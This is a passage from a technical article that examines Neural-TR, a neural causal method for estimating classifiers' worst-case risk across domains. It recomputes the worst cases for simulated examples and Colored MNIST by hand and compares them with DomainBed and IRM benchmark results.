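The two problems coincide only as Λ grows without limit. With a finite Λ, the search can gain some target risk by fitting the sources slightly worse. Suppose that 10% of patients in the only source are ill, that the target shares every mechanism with it, and that the classifier always predicts "healthy". The true risk is 10%. If the model's share of ill patients is q, the search maximizes

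$$q + \Lambda\,\big(0.1 \ln q + 0.9 \ln(1-q)\big)$$

when the likelihood is averaged over patients. The maximum is at q = 31.6% for Λ = 1, at 11.0% for Λ = 10 and at 10.1% for Λ = 100. A small Λ thus overstates the worst case, because the search returns a domain that doesn't quite fit the data.

A very large Λ makes the search harder, since the weights are then trained almost entirely on the likelihood and hardly at all on the risk. Xia and colleagues handle the same trade-off by giving the quantity they want to maximize a large coefficient at first and reducing that coefficient during training, so the model moves towards an extreme early on and then fits the data. Neural-TR, as Jalaldoust and colleagues print it, uses a single constant Λ.

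### Neural-TR, step by step

Solving the whole problem would mean training a network for every variable in every domain, so Neural-TR first reduces the problem. Jalaldoust and colleagues illustrate this in Example 4, which has nine binary features, a binary label, two source domains and a target domain.

1. Keep only the variables that appear in the loss, together with their ancestors in the causal graph. The loss involves the label and the features that the classifier uses. A variable that influences none of these can't affect the risk. In Example 4 the classifier may use every feature, so all ten variables stay.

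2. Split the remaining variables into c-components. The target distribution is then a product with one factor per component, each describing how that component behaves given the variables that feed into it. Example 4 has three:

$$P^*(\mathbf{x}, y) = P^*(c_1, c_2, w_1, w_2)\; P^*(y, w_3 \mid c_2, w_2)\; P^*(z_1, z_2, w_4, w_5 \mid y, w_3)$$

3. For each component, check whether some source shares all of its mechanisms with the target. If one does, train an ordinary generative model on that source's data and freeze it. Source 1 shares the whole first component in Example 4, and source 2 shares the whole second one, including the label.

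4. Build neural causal models of the components that are left, one for each source and one for the target, with shared weights wherever the diagram says that a mechanism is the same. Only the component with $Z_1$, $Z_2$, $W_4$ and $W_5$ is left in Example 4. This requires 4 networks in each of 3 domains, or 12 in all, where the full problem would have 30.

5. Adjust the weights by gradient ascent, a series of small steps in the direction that most increases the objective. The frozen models supply values for the first two components, the target model supplies the third, and the classifier's errors on the resulting cases give the target risk. The source models contribute the likelihood term.

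Freezing a component loses nothing because the source data uniquely determine its behaviour, even when hidden causes connect the variables inside it. The frozen model can have any architecture, so a researcher can use an existing one.

However, Neural-TR can freeze a component only if a single source shares all of that component's mechanisms with the target. In Example 3, X and Y form one component, and neither source shares both mechanisms with the target, so Neural-TR can't freeze it. Finding each mechanism in a different source isn't enough, because the sources don't show how the two mechanisms behave together.

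Another example from Jalaldoust and colleagues, with ten binary variables, shows how much the first three steps can reduce the work. The classifier uses only $X_1$ and $X_4$. The variable $X_3$ drops out because it is not an ancestor of anything in the loss. Source 1 supplies the component containing the label, $X_4$ and $X_5$, and source 2 supplies the one containing $X_6$ to $X_9$. Only $X_1$ and $X_2$ need neural causal models.

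Their Proposition 1 states that the shortcut gives the same answer as Theorem 2 in the limit of large samples. One step of the printed proof treats the noise terms within a component as independent, which they aren't if a hidden cause links the variables. But the factorization the proof reaches is standard and doesn't depend on that step.

### Images

A colour image with 28 × 28 pixels has 2,352 numbers, far too many for a table of types. Neural-TR can handle such images when the part of the system that produces them doesn't change between domains. Jalaldoust and colleagues apply it to Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits printed in red or green so that the colour helps predict the label in the sources. In their diagram, only the mechanism that chooses the colour given the label can change in the target.

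With y for the label, c for the colour and z for the image, the target distribution is

$$P^*(z, y) = P(y) \sum_c P^*(c \mid y)\, P(z \mid c, y)$$

Both sources share P(y) and P(z | c, y) with the target, so Jalaldoust and colleagues can learn these in advance and freeze them. For the images, they use a conditional generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network generates an image for a given label and colour and a second is trained to distinguish generated images from real ones. Only the neural causal model for $P^*(c \mid y)$, the probability of each colour for each label, remains to be trained.

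The search over images is therefore a search over a handful of probabilities, two if the label is binary and ten if it is the digit itself. It could even be done without gradient ascent. Let e(y, c) be the classifier's error rate on images with label y and colour c. The target risk is an average of these error rates, and it is highest when every label always comes in the colour that the classifier handles worse:

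$$\max_{P^*(c \mid y)} R_{P^*}(h) = \sum_y P(y)\, \max_c\, e(y, c)$$

The source likelihood does not affect this maximum, because no source shares the colour mechanism. The image generator can distort the maximum, though, because the search counts all the classifier's errors on generated images, including those caused by unrealistic images.

If the mechanism that generates the images could change, the search could no longer freeze the generator and would have to train a neural causal model of the images. In *Neural Causal Models for Counterfactual Identification and Estimation*, Xia, Pan and Bareinboim (2022) build such models from GANs, which don't require computing the likelihood of an image. The proofs of Jalaldoust and colleagues assume discrete variables and maximum likelihood, so they don't directly cover this case.

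### The alternative: random sampling

For small discrete problems, Jalaldoust and colleagues also search by random sampling, adapting a method that Zhang and colleagues developed for a single domain. The method uses canonical models and starts from a prior, which is a distribution over models before any data are considered. The prior treats all functions as equally likely. It also treats all lists of type probabilities that add up to 1 as equally likely, using a Dirichlet distribution with every parameter equal to 1.

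A Gibbs sampler then draws models that fit the data. It is a procedure that redraws one part of a model at a time while holding the other parts fixed, and it repeats three steps:

- For each data point, draw a value of the hidden noise that could have produced it, given the current functions and probabilities.
- Redraw the functions. If a data point shows what a function returns for some input, keep that value, and otherwise choose one at random.
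- Count how many data points have each noise value, add these counts to the parameters of the Dirichlet distribution, and draw new probabilities from it.

Jalaldoust and colleagues discard the early draws because these still depend on the arbitrary starting point. Each of the 10,000 draws they keep supplies the mechanisms that the target shares with the sources. The rest of the target model comes from the prior, since there is no target data. They take the top of the resulting distribution of risks as their estimate of the worst case.

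However, the worst target may be very unusual. In Example 2, the classifier that always predicts 0 has a worst-case risk of about 80%. Its risk in any target is 0.2 + 0.6 × P(odd parity), so it approaches the worst case when, for example, one cause is almost always present and the other nine are almost always absent.

Now suppose that the sampler draws the frequency $p_j$ of each cause at random between 0 and 1. The parity is odd with probability

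$$\frac{1 - (1-2p_1)(1-2p_2)\cdots(1-2p_{10})}{2}$$

Each factor in the product lies between −1 and 1 and averages about 0.5 in absolute value, so the product of ten is usually tiny and the parity is odd close to half the time. Among 10,000 independent draws, the highest probability of odd parity is typically about 55%. The sampler would then report a worst-case risk of about 53%, when the true one is 80%.

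Zhang and colleagues prove how many draws are enough to estimate a percentile of the distribution. Their formula requires 3,506 independent draws to be 95% sure of an estimate within a tolerance of 0.05, and they use at least 4,000. The tolerance is in probability rather than risk, so it limits how much of the distribution lies beyond the reported figure, but not how far beyond that figure the risk can go.

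The exact top of the sampler's distribution does not converge to the true worst case as the data grow, although Jalaldoust and colleagues' Theorem 4 states that it does. If a coin lands heads 10% of the time, then even after a million tosses the distribution gives some minute probability to a coin that lands heads 99% of the time. The exact top therefore stays at 100% however much data there are. A high percentile does converge to the worst case, provided that the data grow first and the percentile then rises towards 100%. The highest of 10,000 draws behaves like a percentile of this kind, so it can fall short of the worst case even with unlimited data.

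### What the guarantees need

The neural search has guarantees only under ideal conditions. Besides a correct selection diagram, Theorem 2 and Proposition 1 need all of the following:

- The variables must be discrete, with finitely many values.
- The data from every source must grow without limit.
- The networks must be large enough to represent any mechanism that the graph allows.
- Λ must grow without limit, if the search uses the combined objective.
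- The search must find the global optimum, the best of all possible settings of the weights.

Jalaldoust and colleagues don't say how much data or how large a network would be enough for a given accuracy. In their simulations, they use seven-layer networks and evaluate each model on 1,000 sampled cases per pass through training. A risk estimated from 1,000 cases has a standard error of up to 1.6 percentage points. In their slides, they describe the amount of computation as "possibly large".

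Reaching the global optimum is the most doubtful of these conditions, because gradient ascent doesn't guarantee it and stops wherever small changes no longer help. This can easily happen with the classifier that always predicts 0. If the search starts with every cause present in half of the target cases, changing the frequency of one cause still leaves the parity odd exactly half the time, because the other causes are still present in half of the cases. The slope is zero in every direction, so the search stays at a risk of 50%. Starting slightly away from that point barely helps. With the other frequencies at 0.4, raising one from 0 to 1 would change the probability of odd parity by about 0.00005 percentage points, far too little to notice in 1,000 sampled cases.

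Xia and colleagues note that with "perfect optimization and unbounded resources", their upward and downward searches would reach the same value whenever the data determine the effect. In practice, they count the effect as determined if the two results differ by less than a threshold, and they try thresholds of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.05.

### Why an unfinished search errs low

If a search stops early, the target domain it has reached is still plausible, provided that the source models fit the data and weights are shared where the diagram requires it. The worst-case risk is therefore at least as high as the classifier's risk in that domain. It may be much higher, because the search may have missed worse domains. A result of 60% is enough to prove that the classifier has a serious weakness, but a low result such as 20% doesn't prove that it is safe.

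Proving an upper limit on the risk requires an argument that covers every plausible domain at once. The hand calculation for Example 3 included such an argument, which ruled out any risk above 95.75%. Linear programming software can produce these proofs automatically, but gradient ascent on neural networks can't.

Jalaldoust and colleagues run their neural search ten times from different random starting points and plot the average. But each run that fits the sources gives a lower bound on the true worst-case risk, apart from sampling error. The highest of the ten is therefore a better estimate than the average, ideally after remeasuring the risk on fresh samples from that run's target.

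Jalaldoust and colleagues report that the neural search and the Gibbs sampler roughly match on their simulated examples, but this agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks because both methods tend to miss extreme targets. In the parity example, one would stop at 50% and the other at about 53%, while the true worst case is 80%.

The search can also overestimate the worst-case risk if it fits the sources poorly. If Λ is too small, or the networks are too simple to reproduce the source data, the search can end in a domain that is inconsistent with those data, where the risk may exceed the true worst case. One should therefore check that the source models reproduce the source data before treating a high figure as a real weakness. Passing this check doesn't show that a low figure is correct, because a search can fit every source perfectly and still miss the worst target.

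## What worst cases has the search found, and are they the true maxima?

Jalaldoust and colleagues ran Neural-TR on two small artificial systems (Examples 2 and 3 above), two simulated medical problems and coloured images of handwritten digits. The small systems can be used to check the search because their worst cases can be calculated exactly. The right-hand column below comes from hand calculations, not from the paper.

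| System | Classifier | Worst case in the paper | Worst case by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example 2 | $h_1(c,w)$, parity of the causes corrected by W | about 90% | 100% |
| Example 2 | $h_2(c)$, parity of the causes | about the same as in the sources (20%) | 20% |
| Example 2 | $h_3(z)$, repeats Z | 5% | 10% |
| Example 3 | ¬x, the opposite of X | 18% | 95.75% |

The paper's figure is too low in three of the four rows, by a factor of five in the last row.

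### Example 2: one target that is worst for all three classifiers

In Example 2, Y is the parity of ten causes, flipped when the hidden variable U is 1. Z equals Y 90% of the time and W otherwise. Only the mechanisms of the causes and of W may change.

In the sources, W is a noisy copy of U. But nothing prevents W from being the opposite of U in the target, since its mechanism is free. Suppose also that all ten causes are always 0 there, so that their parity is 0 and Y equals U:

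| U | Share of cases | Y | W | $h_1$ predicts | $h_2$ predicts | $h_3$ predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 (1 in a tenth of these cases) |
| 1 | 20% | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 (0 in a tenth of these cases) |

$h_1$ is always wrong, $h_2$ is wrong 20% of the time and $h_3$ is wrong 10% of the time. No target can be worse for any of them, because risk can't exceed 100% and, as shown earlier, the risk of $h_2$ is always 20% and that of $h_3$ is at most 10%. Jalaldoust and colleagues state the 10% limit in their slides, but their search gives 5%.

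The risk of $h_3$ reaches 10% only with both changes in the target. If W were the opposite of U but the parity of the causes were odd half the time, W would differ from Y in only half the cases, and the risk would be 5%.

The errors in the reported figures don't change the ranking, with $h_3$ ahead of $h_2$ and $h_1$ far behind. Jalaldoust and colleagues also report that Causal Robust Optimization (CRO), their algorithm for retraining a classifier on worst-case domains, arrived at exactly $h_3$ in this example. They call this the best possible classifier in the worst case, and a hand calculation supports them, at least among classifiers that always give the same answer to the same input. Consider a classifier that disagrees with $h_3$ on some combination of causes, W and Z. A plausible target can have those causes in nearly every case, and W can be either a copy of U or its opposite. Going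 through the combinations of W and Z shows that one of these two targets makes the classifier wrong in at least 18% of cases:

| Input on which the classifier disagrees with $h_3$, when the causes have even parity | Target that exposes it | Risk there is at least |
|---|---|---|
| W = 0, Z = 0 | W copies U | 80% |
| W = 1, Z = 1 | W copies U | 20% |
| W = 1, Z = 0 | W is the opposite of U | 72% |
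| W = 0, Z = 1 | W is the opposite of U | 18% |

For causes with odd parity, the same four percentages appear in a different order. So any classifier that disagrees with $h_3$ has a worst-case risk higher than $h_3$'s 10%. Retraining found the right classifier even though the search understated that classifier's worst-case risk by half.

### Example 3: a low worst case that isn't one

Example 3 has a single binary input X, so there are only four deterministic classifiers: x, ¬x, always 0 and always 1. Jalaldoust and colleagues evaluate all four and conclude that ¬x does well even in the worst case, with a risk of 18%, and that no other function of X does better.

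The linear program solved earlier gives 95.75% for ¬x, and its other solutions are just as informative. X equals 1 in 14% of target cases, and Y is restricted in only one way: at least 4.25% of cases must have X = 0 and Y = 1. Apart from that, Y can be anything. This gives the following worst cases, again by hand:

| Classifier | Risk in source 1 | Risk in source 2 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
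| x | 90.5% | 94.55% | 100% |
| ¬x | 9.5% | 5.45% | 95.75% |
| always 0 | 23% | 90.5% | 100% |
| always 1 | 77% | 9.5% | 95.75% |

The classifier "always 1" is wrong about 77% of the cases in source 1, yet it has the same worst case as ¬x. Both predict Y = 1 when X = 0, so they are right about the 4.25% of cases that the target must contain, but they can be wrong about all the others.

So ¬x at best ties for the lowest worst-case risk among the four classifiers. Tossing a coin has a lower worst-case risk than any of them, because its risk is 50% in every domain. The example instead shows that the source domains provide so little information about Y in the target that no classifier can offer a useful guarantee.

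It is hard to see how the paper's second method, the Gibbs sampler, could have agreed with 18%. In source 1, 72.25% of cases have X = 1 and Y = 0. Each of these follows either the rule "always 0" or "opposite", and the data don't determine how many follow each. The sampler's prior makes every split equally likely. In the target, ¬x is wrong whenever a case follows "always 0" and has X = 0. Only 14% of target cases have X = 1, so if more than 32% of cases follow "always 0", more than 18% must also have X = 0, and ¬x is wrong on all of them. That should happen in about 56% of the sampler's draws, so the top of its distribution should be far above 18%. Jalaldoust and colleagues write that the sampler's upper bounds match their main analysis.

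### What could explain the shortfalls?

There are several candidates, and the published information doesn't decide between them.

The search may have stopped at a local optimum, where no small change raises the risk. It is reasonable to suspect this for $h_3$, because its reported 5% is exactly the risk when the parity of the causes is odd half the time. A search that starts near that point can get stuck there, as described earlier for the classifier that always predicts 0. But the same 5% would also appear if the simulation had left the causes as they are in source 2.

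The plotted lines are means over ten runs, which could hide better individual results. The mean for $h_1$ would be 90% if nine runs reached 100% and one failed completely. Similarly, in Example 3, nine runs at 9.5% and one at 95.75% would average 18.1%. These are only illustrations, since many other combinations give the same means.

The simulations may also have contained more structure than the diagram shows. For example, a search that used the printed functions of Example 3 as well as the graph would find that ¬x is wrong 9.5% of the time in any target that changes only the noise of X. The reported 18% lies between this figure and the 95.75% that the graph alone allows. Swapping the roles of the two sources, as the slides do, doesn't explain the 18%, because the worst case is still above 91%.

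A minimum probability for every combination of values would also lower the worst-case risk. *Adapting, Fast and Slow* (Jalaldoust and Bareinboim, 2025), a later paper on reusing mechanisms across domains, assumes that every combination has a probability above some known number ε. Example 2 has 13 binary variables and therefore 8,192 combinations. Because $h_1$ is correct on half of them, a floor of about 0.0024% for each would cap its risk at 90%. But the 2024 paper has no such floor, and a floor could not explain the result in Example 3. There, ¬x is correct on two of the four combinations, so the floor would have to be 41% to bring its risk down to 18%, and four combinations cannot each have a probability of 41%.

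Setting Λ, the weight on fitting the source data, too small can't by itself explain the shortfalls, because a search that reaches its optimum would then overstate the worst case, as shown earlier. Something else must contribute, such as a search that didn't reach its optimum.

Later work on a related problem also suggests that neural searches miss exact bounds. *Estimating Causal Bounds from Observational Data With Neural Generative Models* (2026) introduces a neural method that bounds the effects of interventions in a single domain with discrete variables. The method calculates the model's probabilities exactly instead of sampling them, solves the problem at several penalty strengths and extrapolates to the point where the penalty no longer distorts the answer. In simulations, its bounds were consistently more accurate than those of the other neural methods tested, and competitive with analytical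 bounds.

In the earlier example of patients in a single hospital, where the true risk was 10%, the penalized search returned 10.98% with Λ = 10 and 10.09% with Λ = 100. Plotting these values against 1/Λ and extending the straight line to 1/Λ = 0 gives 9.99%. This extrapolation corrects for the penalty, but it would not fix a search that had stopped at the wrong optimum.

### The two medical simulations

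Jalaldoust and colleagues add two simulations, each with a single source. In both, they measure the mean squared error of predicted probabilities, so always predicting 0.5 gives an error of 0.25.

The first simulation concerns smoking and lung cancer. Smoking leads to tar in the lungs, and tar leads to cancer. Demographic factors and a hidden cause each affect both smoking and cancer. Only the mechanism that determines smoking may change in the target domain. One predictor uses demographics, smoking and tar, another uses demographics and tar, and the third uses demographics alone. All three have a worst-case error close to 0.4, according to both the neural search and the sampler.

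The printed formulas don't produce this result. In them, tar is present only if s − 0.5u − 1 is above zero, where s (smoking) and u (noise) are each 0 or 1. That never happens, so nobody has tar. Cancer is then certain if a person's average demographic score is below −1, impossible if it is above 0, and has a 50% chance in between. The predictor that uses only demographics is uncertain only in that middle range, which contains fewer than half of all people, so its error would be below 0.125 in every plausible target. Either the simulation used other formulas or the plot shows some other measure of error.

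The demographic scores are also continuous, but the guarantees for Neural-TR assume discrete variables. *Consistency of Neural Causal Partial Identification* (2024), which studies the same kind of search in a single domain, notes that nobody had shown, for general variables, how closely neural causal models approximate the true bounds or whether they converge to them.

The second simulation predicts Alzheimer's disease in a hospital with no data. The recorded variables are treatments for hypertension and depression, blood pressure, the disease itself and a symptom of it. Only the mechanism that determines blood pressure may differ between hospitals. In the worst case, the predictor that uses the two treatments and blood pressure does no better than chance, and neither does the one that uses blood pressure alone. The predictor that uses the symptom does better, for the same reason as $h_3$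 in Example 2: the disease produces the symptom in the same way everywhere.

But its advantage is small. With the printed formulas, the symptom appears in 69% of people with the disease and 31% of those without it. In the source, about 46% of people have the disease, so the predictor gives a probability of disease of 0.65 when the symptom is present and 0.27 when it is absent. Its average error is about 0.245 for people with the disease and 0.184 for those without it. The error therefore stays below 0.25 for any mix of patients in the target, but it could come close to that.

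### Colored MNIST: the set-up and the results

The last experiment uses Colored MNIST, the red and green digits introduced in the section on neural search. *How Does Distribution Matching Help Domain Generalization* (2024) describes the usual recipe:

1. Give digits from 0 to 4 the label 0 and digits from 5 to 9 the label 1.
2. Flip each label with probability 25%.
3. Colour each image red or green, with a fixed probability that the colour matches the (possibly flipped) label.

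The agreement rate is the probability in the third step. Jalaldoust and colleagues use two sources with agreement rates of 90% and 80%, where red is paired with label 1. Colour therefore predicts the label better than the digit does, since the digit predicts it correctly 75% of the time. In the target, only the mechanism that chooses the colour may change.

They trained classifiers with three standard methods and searched for the worst case of each:

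| Classifier | Worst case in the paper | Ideal version, by hand |
|---|---|---|
| ERM (lowest pooled error) | about 95% | 100% |
| Group DRO (lowest error on the worst source) | 90% | 100% |
| IRM (same best predictor in every source) | 65% | 25% |
| Random guessing | 50% | 50% |
| Classifier trained on grey-scale images | 25% | 25% |

The ideal version of each method has unlimited data and perfect training. When the digit and the colour point to different labels, the colour is more likely to be right in both sources. The classifier with the lowest error in each source therefore follows the colour and ignores the digit, with errors of 10% and 20%. Ideal ERM and group DRO would both choose this classifier, which is always wrong in a target where the colours are reversed. IRM is meant to reject colour because it is right 90% of the time in one source and 80% in the other, so an ideal IRM classifier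 would use only the digit. This requires a loss that depends on the predicted probability. With 0-1 loss, the best answer given the colour is the same in both sources, so IRM wouldn't reject colour.

The second column refers to trained networks, which may use the digit to some extent, so their true worst cases may well be below 100%. The gap between 95% and 100% is therefore not a sign that the search failed, unlike in Examples 2 and 3. If the 65% for IRM is accurate, it shows that the trained network still relied heavily on colour.

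No classifier can have a worst-case error below 25%, because in one plausible target the colours are chosen by coin flip and reveal nothing about the label, while the digit indicates the wrong label a quarter of the time. A classifier that reads digits perfectly and ignores colour is wrong 25% of the time in every plausible target, so its worst case is the best possible. The classifier that CRO produced also ended at about 25%.

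The paper's appendix describes the label as the digit itself, but the results fit only the two-label version, since guessing among ten digits would be wrong 90% of the time.

### Four error rates are enough

As shown earlier, the worst target in this experiment gives every label the colour that the classifier handles worse. Four error rates, one for each combination of label and colour, are therefore enough to calculate the worst case. An invented classifier shows how this works when the two labels are equally common:

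| | Red images | Green images | Larger error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label 0 | 94% | 8% | 94% |
| Label 1 | 6% | 90% | 90% |

Its worst-case error is 92%, the average of 94% and 90%. In the sources, most images have the colour that the classifier associates with their label, so its errors there are only 15.5% and 24%.

The search is also much easier here than in the other examples. The risk is linear in the two unknown probabilities, so there are no false peaks. Making a label's harder colour more likely always raises the risk, unless the two colours are equally hard. The parity problem that may have trapped the search in Example 2 can't arise.

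### Do the results depend on generated images?

Neural-TR measured these risks on images from the conditional generative adversarial network (GAN) described earlier, not on real MNIST images. One can object that a classifier's mistakes on such images may be due more to the generator than to the classifier.

If the generator draws illegible digits, a classifier that relies on digits will make mistakes that it wouldn't make on real images, and its worst case will look too high. If the generator leaves out unusual images, the worst case could look too low. For example, a quarter of the images with label 1 show a digit from 0 to 4 because of the flipped labels. If the generator drew only digits from 5 to 9 for label 1 and only digits from 0 to 4 for label 0, a classifier that reads every digit correctly would appear to make no mistakes.

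The worst case also depends on the images that appeared least often in the generator's training data. For a classifier that relies on colour, the worst target consists entirely of images whose colour doesn't match their label. Such images make up only about 15% of the source data if the two sources are the same size. The generator was fairly simple, with five fully connected layers, and was trained for 200 passes through the data.

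Badly drawn digits would have little effect on the ERM and group DRO classifiers, which mostly follow colour, as long as the colours were right. They could affect the IRM figure more, because a network that uses both the digit and the colour could rely more on colour when the digit is unclear. The 25% for the grey-scale classifier can be measured directly in the sources, without a generator, because that classifier gets no colour information and so has the same risk in every plausible target.

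An older result on real images allows a rough check of the 95% for ERM. In *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), which introduced both IRM and Colored MNIST, a classifier trained with ERM on the same two agreement rates was right 17.1% of the time in a test domain with an agreement rate of 10%. Let m be its error rate on images whose colour matches the label and u its error rate on the rest. Then

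$$0.1\,m + 0.9\,u = 0.829$$

Since m can't be negative, u is at most 92.1%. If we assume that the classifier would do no worse than guessing when colours are chosen by coin flip, then m and u average at most 50%, so u is at least 91.1%. With error rates this extreme, the mismatched colour is the harder one for both labels, so u is the worst-case risk. This classifier's worst case on real images is therefore between 91% and 92%, give or take about a percentage point for variation between training runs.

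That is three or four percentage points below the 95% from generated images. The difference could come from the generator or from the two papers training different networks. Either way, the GAN isn't the main reason for the high figure, because a classifier trained the same way on the same kind of data has a worst case above 90% without the GAN.

The generator is unnecessary for the published classifiers themselves, because their four error rates, one for each combination of label and colour, can be measured on images held out from the sources. These rates apply in every domain because the mechanism that turns a label and a colour into an image is always the same. Among 10,000 held-out images, about 1,500 would have a mismatched colour, enough to estimate an error rate of 95% with a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points. Since the colours in this data set are artificial, one could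 also colour every test image both ways and use all of them.

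## Why are worst-case risks so much higher than published benchmark figures?

On Colored MNIST, Jalaldoust and colleagues report worst-case risks of about 95% for ERM, 90% for group DRO and 65% for IRM. In a widely used benchmark from 2020, all three have error rates of about 48% on images generated the same way. IRM's error rate is 33% in the paper that introduced it.

Worst-case risks could be higher because the search isn't tied to one held-out domain and can find a harder one. The benchmark may also average over easy and hard domains, the researchers may have trained or selected their classifiers differently, or the search itself may be wrong. Colored MNIST is simple enough to separate these causes by hand, and for IRM the harder domain explains very little of the gap.

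### How the benchmarks arrive at a number

*Invariant Risk Minimization* uses a single split, with agreement rates of 90% and 80% in the sources and 10% in the test domain, where most colours are therefore reversed. The published accuracies, which are averages over ten runs, correspond to these error rates:

| Classifier | Error in the sources | Error in the test domain |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 12.6% | 82.9% |
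| IRM | 29.2% | 33.1% |
| ERM on grey-scale images | 26.5% | 27.0% |

The paper has no figure for group DRO.

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) introduced DomainBed, a suite of seven image datasets, and compared nine training methods on it. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz held out each domain of a dataset in turn, trained on the others and averaged the results. Their Colored MNIST has three domains, in which color agrees with the label 90%, 80% and 10% of the time.

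Every method has hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate that someone must choose before training. For each method and held-out domain, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz try 20 random settings and then pick one by each of three rules:

- Source validation picks the classifier with the highest accuracy on images set aside from the sources.
- Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation trains on all sources but one, tests on the missing one, and repeats this for each source. It picks the settings with the best average and retrains on all the sources.
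- Oracle selection picks the classifier with the highest accuracy on images from the held-out domain itself. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't consider this a valid way to benchmark, because it requires data from the target.

They ran the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total. These are their error rates on Colored MNIST:

| Selection rule | Method | 90% agreement held out | 80% held out | 10% held out | Average |
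|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source validation | ERM | 27.3% | 26.8% | 90.0% | 48.0% |
| | IRM | 28.0% | 26.8% | 89.9% | 48.2% |
| | Group DRO | 27.3% | 26.9% | 90.0% | 48.0% |
| Leave-one-domain-out | ERM | 54.0% | 53.4% | 90.0% | 65.8% |
| | IRM | 50.7% | 50.5% | 90.0% | 63.7% |
| | Group DRO | 63.3% | 50.1% | 89.8% | 67.8% |
| Oracle | ERM | 27.7% | 26.9% | 70.0% | 41.5% |
| | IRM | 27.3% | 27.2% | 34.8% | 29.8% |
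| | Group DRO | 26.7% | 27.1% | 62.6% | 38.8% |

### The average combines three different classifiers

A classifier that uses only colour has risks of 10%, 20% and 90% in the three domains. Its average risk is 40%, but its worst-case risk is 100%. Averaging alone could therefore make a useless classifier look mediocre.

But the DomainBed average works differently, because Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz train a new classifier for each held-out domain. When they hold out one of the domains with mostly matching colours, the reversed domain is among the sources. Colour is then unreliable in training, and the classifier learns to read the digit. With unlimited data, ERM would use whichever clue is right more often in the pooled sources, and the digit is right 75% of the time:

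| Held-out agreement | Pooled agreement in the sources | ERM follows | Held-out error by hand | Published | Worst-case risk by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 45% | the digit | 25% | 27.3% | 25% |
| 80% | 50% | the digit | 25% | 26.8% | 25% |
| 10% | 85% | the colour | 90% | 90.0% | 100% |
| Average | | | 46.7% | 48.0% | 50% |

The published figures are close to the hand calculation, so the 48% is an average over three classifiers rather than the error rate of any one of them. Two are wrong about a quarter of the time in any plausible target, and the third would be wrong every time if all the colours were reversed.

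The average also depends on which domains a benchmark includes. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) added a fourth domain to Colored MNIST. When the added domain had an agreement rate of 70%, the worst held-out accuracy remained far below the median. When its colours were 80% reversed, the worst accuracy came much closer to the median.

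The same hand calculation explains both results. With the 70% domain added, the sources for the reversed domain have a pooled agreement of 80%. Colour still predicts the label better than the digit does, and the held-out error is 90%. With the mostly reversed domain added instead, pooled agreement drops to 63%, so ERM relies on the digit and its error is 25%. The average error over held-out domains falls from 47% to 25% with the mostly reversed domain. It also falls with the 70% domain, to 41%, even though the error on the reversed domain does not improve.

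Averaging over datasets hides the worst case even more. The reversed domain is one of three domains in one of seven datasets, so its weight in the overall DomainBed score is 1/21. With oracle selection, IRM is 35 percentage points more accurate than ERM in that domain, which adds only 1.7 points to its overall score. IRM does slightly worse than ERM on most of the other datasets, so the overall accuracies are 69.2% for IRM and 68.9% for ERM.

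Some recent work is more careful about such averages. *A Controlled Evaluation of Curvature Inspired Scalar Feature Scaling for Domain Generalization* (2026) reports an average over four image datasets but limits the result to those datasets, because they are not a random sample of all possible tasks.

### The reversed domain stops short of the extreme

Even in the reversed domain, 10% of images have the colour that matches their label. If a classifier's error rate is m on matching images and u on mismatched ones, its risk at an agreement rate of q is

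$$q\,m + (1-q)\,u$$

When mismatched colours are harder for both labels, the worst-case risk is u, reached at an agreement rate of zero. The held-out risk is lower by q(u − m), which is at most 10 percentage points when q is 10%. A classifier that uses only colour has m = 0 and u = 100%, so its held-out risk is the full 10 points lower.

*When is invariance useful in an Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem ?* (2020) drew ten colour settings at random between 0 and 1 and reported the worst accuracy among them rather than the average. The classifier stayed fixed across these domains, as it does in the search for a worst-case domain. For a classifier that follows colour, the highest of ten random risks is 91% on average, so ten random domains get about as close to the extreme as DomainBed's single reversed domain.

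### Selection can matter more than the domain

The selection rule has a much larger effect on IRM. In the reversed domain, its error is 90% with source validation and 35% with oracle selection. The training method, data and held-out domain are the same in both cases.

Source validation fails here because, in the two sources with mostly matching colours, a classifier that follows colour is right 85% of the time and one that reads the digit perfectly is right only 75% of the time. Any rule that rewards accuracy on these sources will choose the colour-follower if one is available. At least one of the 20 IRM settings mostly learned to ignore colour, but source validation couldn't identify it, so the 90% error for IRM doesn't show that IRM is unable to ignore colour.

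Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation fails in a different way, by favouring settings under which the network learns nothing. Suppose the sources have agreement rates of 80% and 10%. A network trained on the first follows the colour and is right 10% of the time on the second. A network trained on the second learns the opposite colour rule and is right 20% of the time on the first. Settings under which the network learns from colour therefore average about 15% accuracy, whereas settings under which it learns nothing average 50%. This probably explains why so many of the method's errors in the table are close to 50%.

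IRM is especially sensitive to its settings. In practice, it multiplies the network's output by a fixed number, 1, and checks in each source whether a slightly different number would lower the risk. It penalizes the network if so:

$$\text{penalty in source } e \;=\; \big\lVert \nabla_{w \mid w=1}\, R^e(w\cdot\Phi) \big\rVert^2$$

Here Φ is the network's output and $R^e$ is its risk in source e. A network that follows colour should be more confident where colour is 90% reliable than where it is 80% reliable, so no single scaling suits both sources and the penalty stays above zero. A network that reads the digit can bring the penalty to zero, because the digit is 75% reliable in both sources. However, a network that gives both labels equal probability on every image can also bring it to zero. The network therefore follows colour if the penalty has too little weight, and may learn nothing if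 it has too much.

*Fishr* (2021) lists the settings behind the original IRM result. They came from a random search over 50 trials and include a penalty weight of about 91,257, applied only after 190 warm-up iterations. If the search included weak penalties, training accuracy can't have been the only selection criterion, because weak penalties would have given higher training accuracy.

Other groups had trouble getting IRM to work on similar data. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) ran the original code on another set of coloured digits, dividing the training data into domains in two ways. IRM never did better than ERM. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) varied the loss function and the network on Colored MNIST, and found IRM's failures more visible in some combinations than others.

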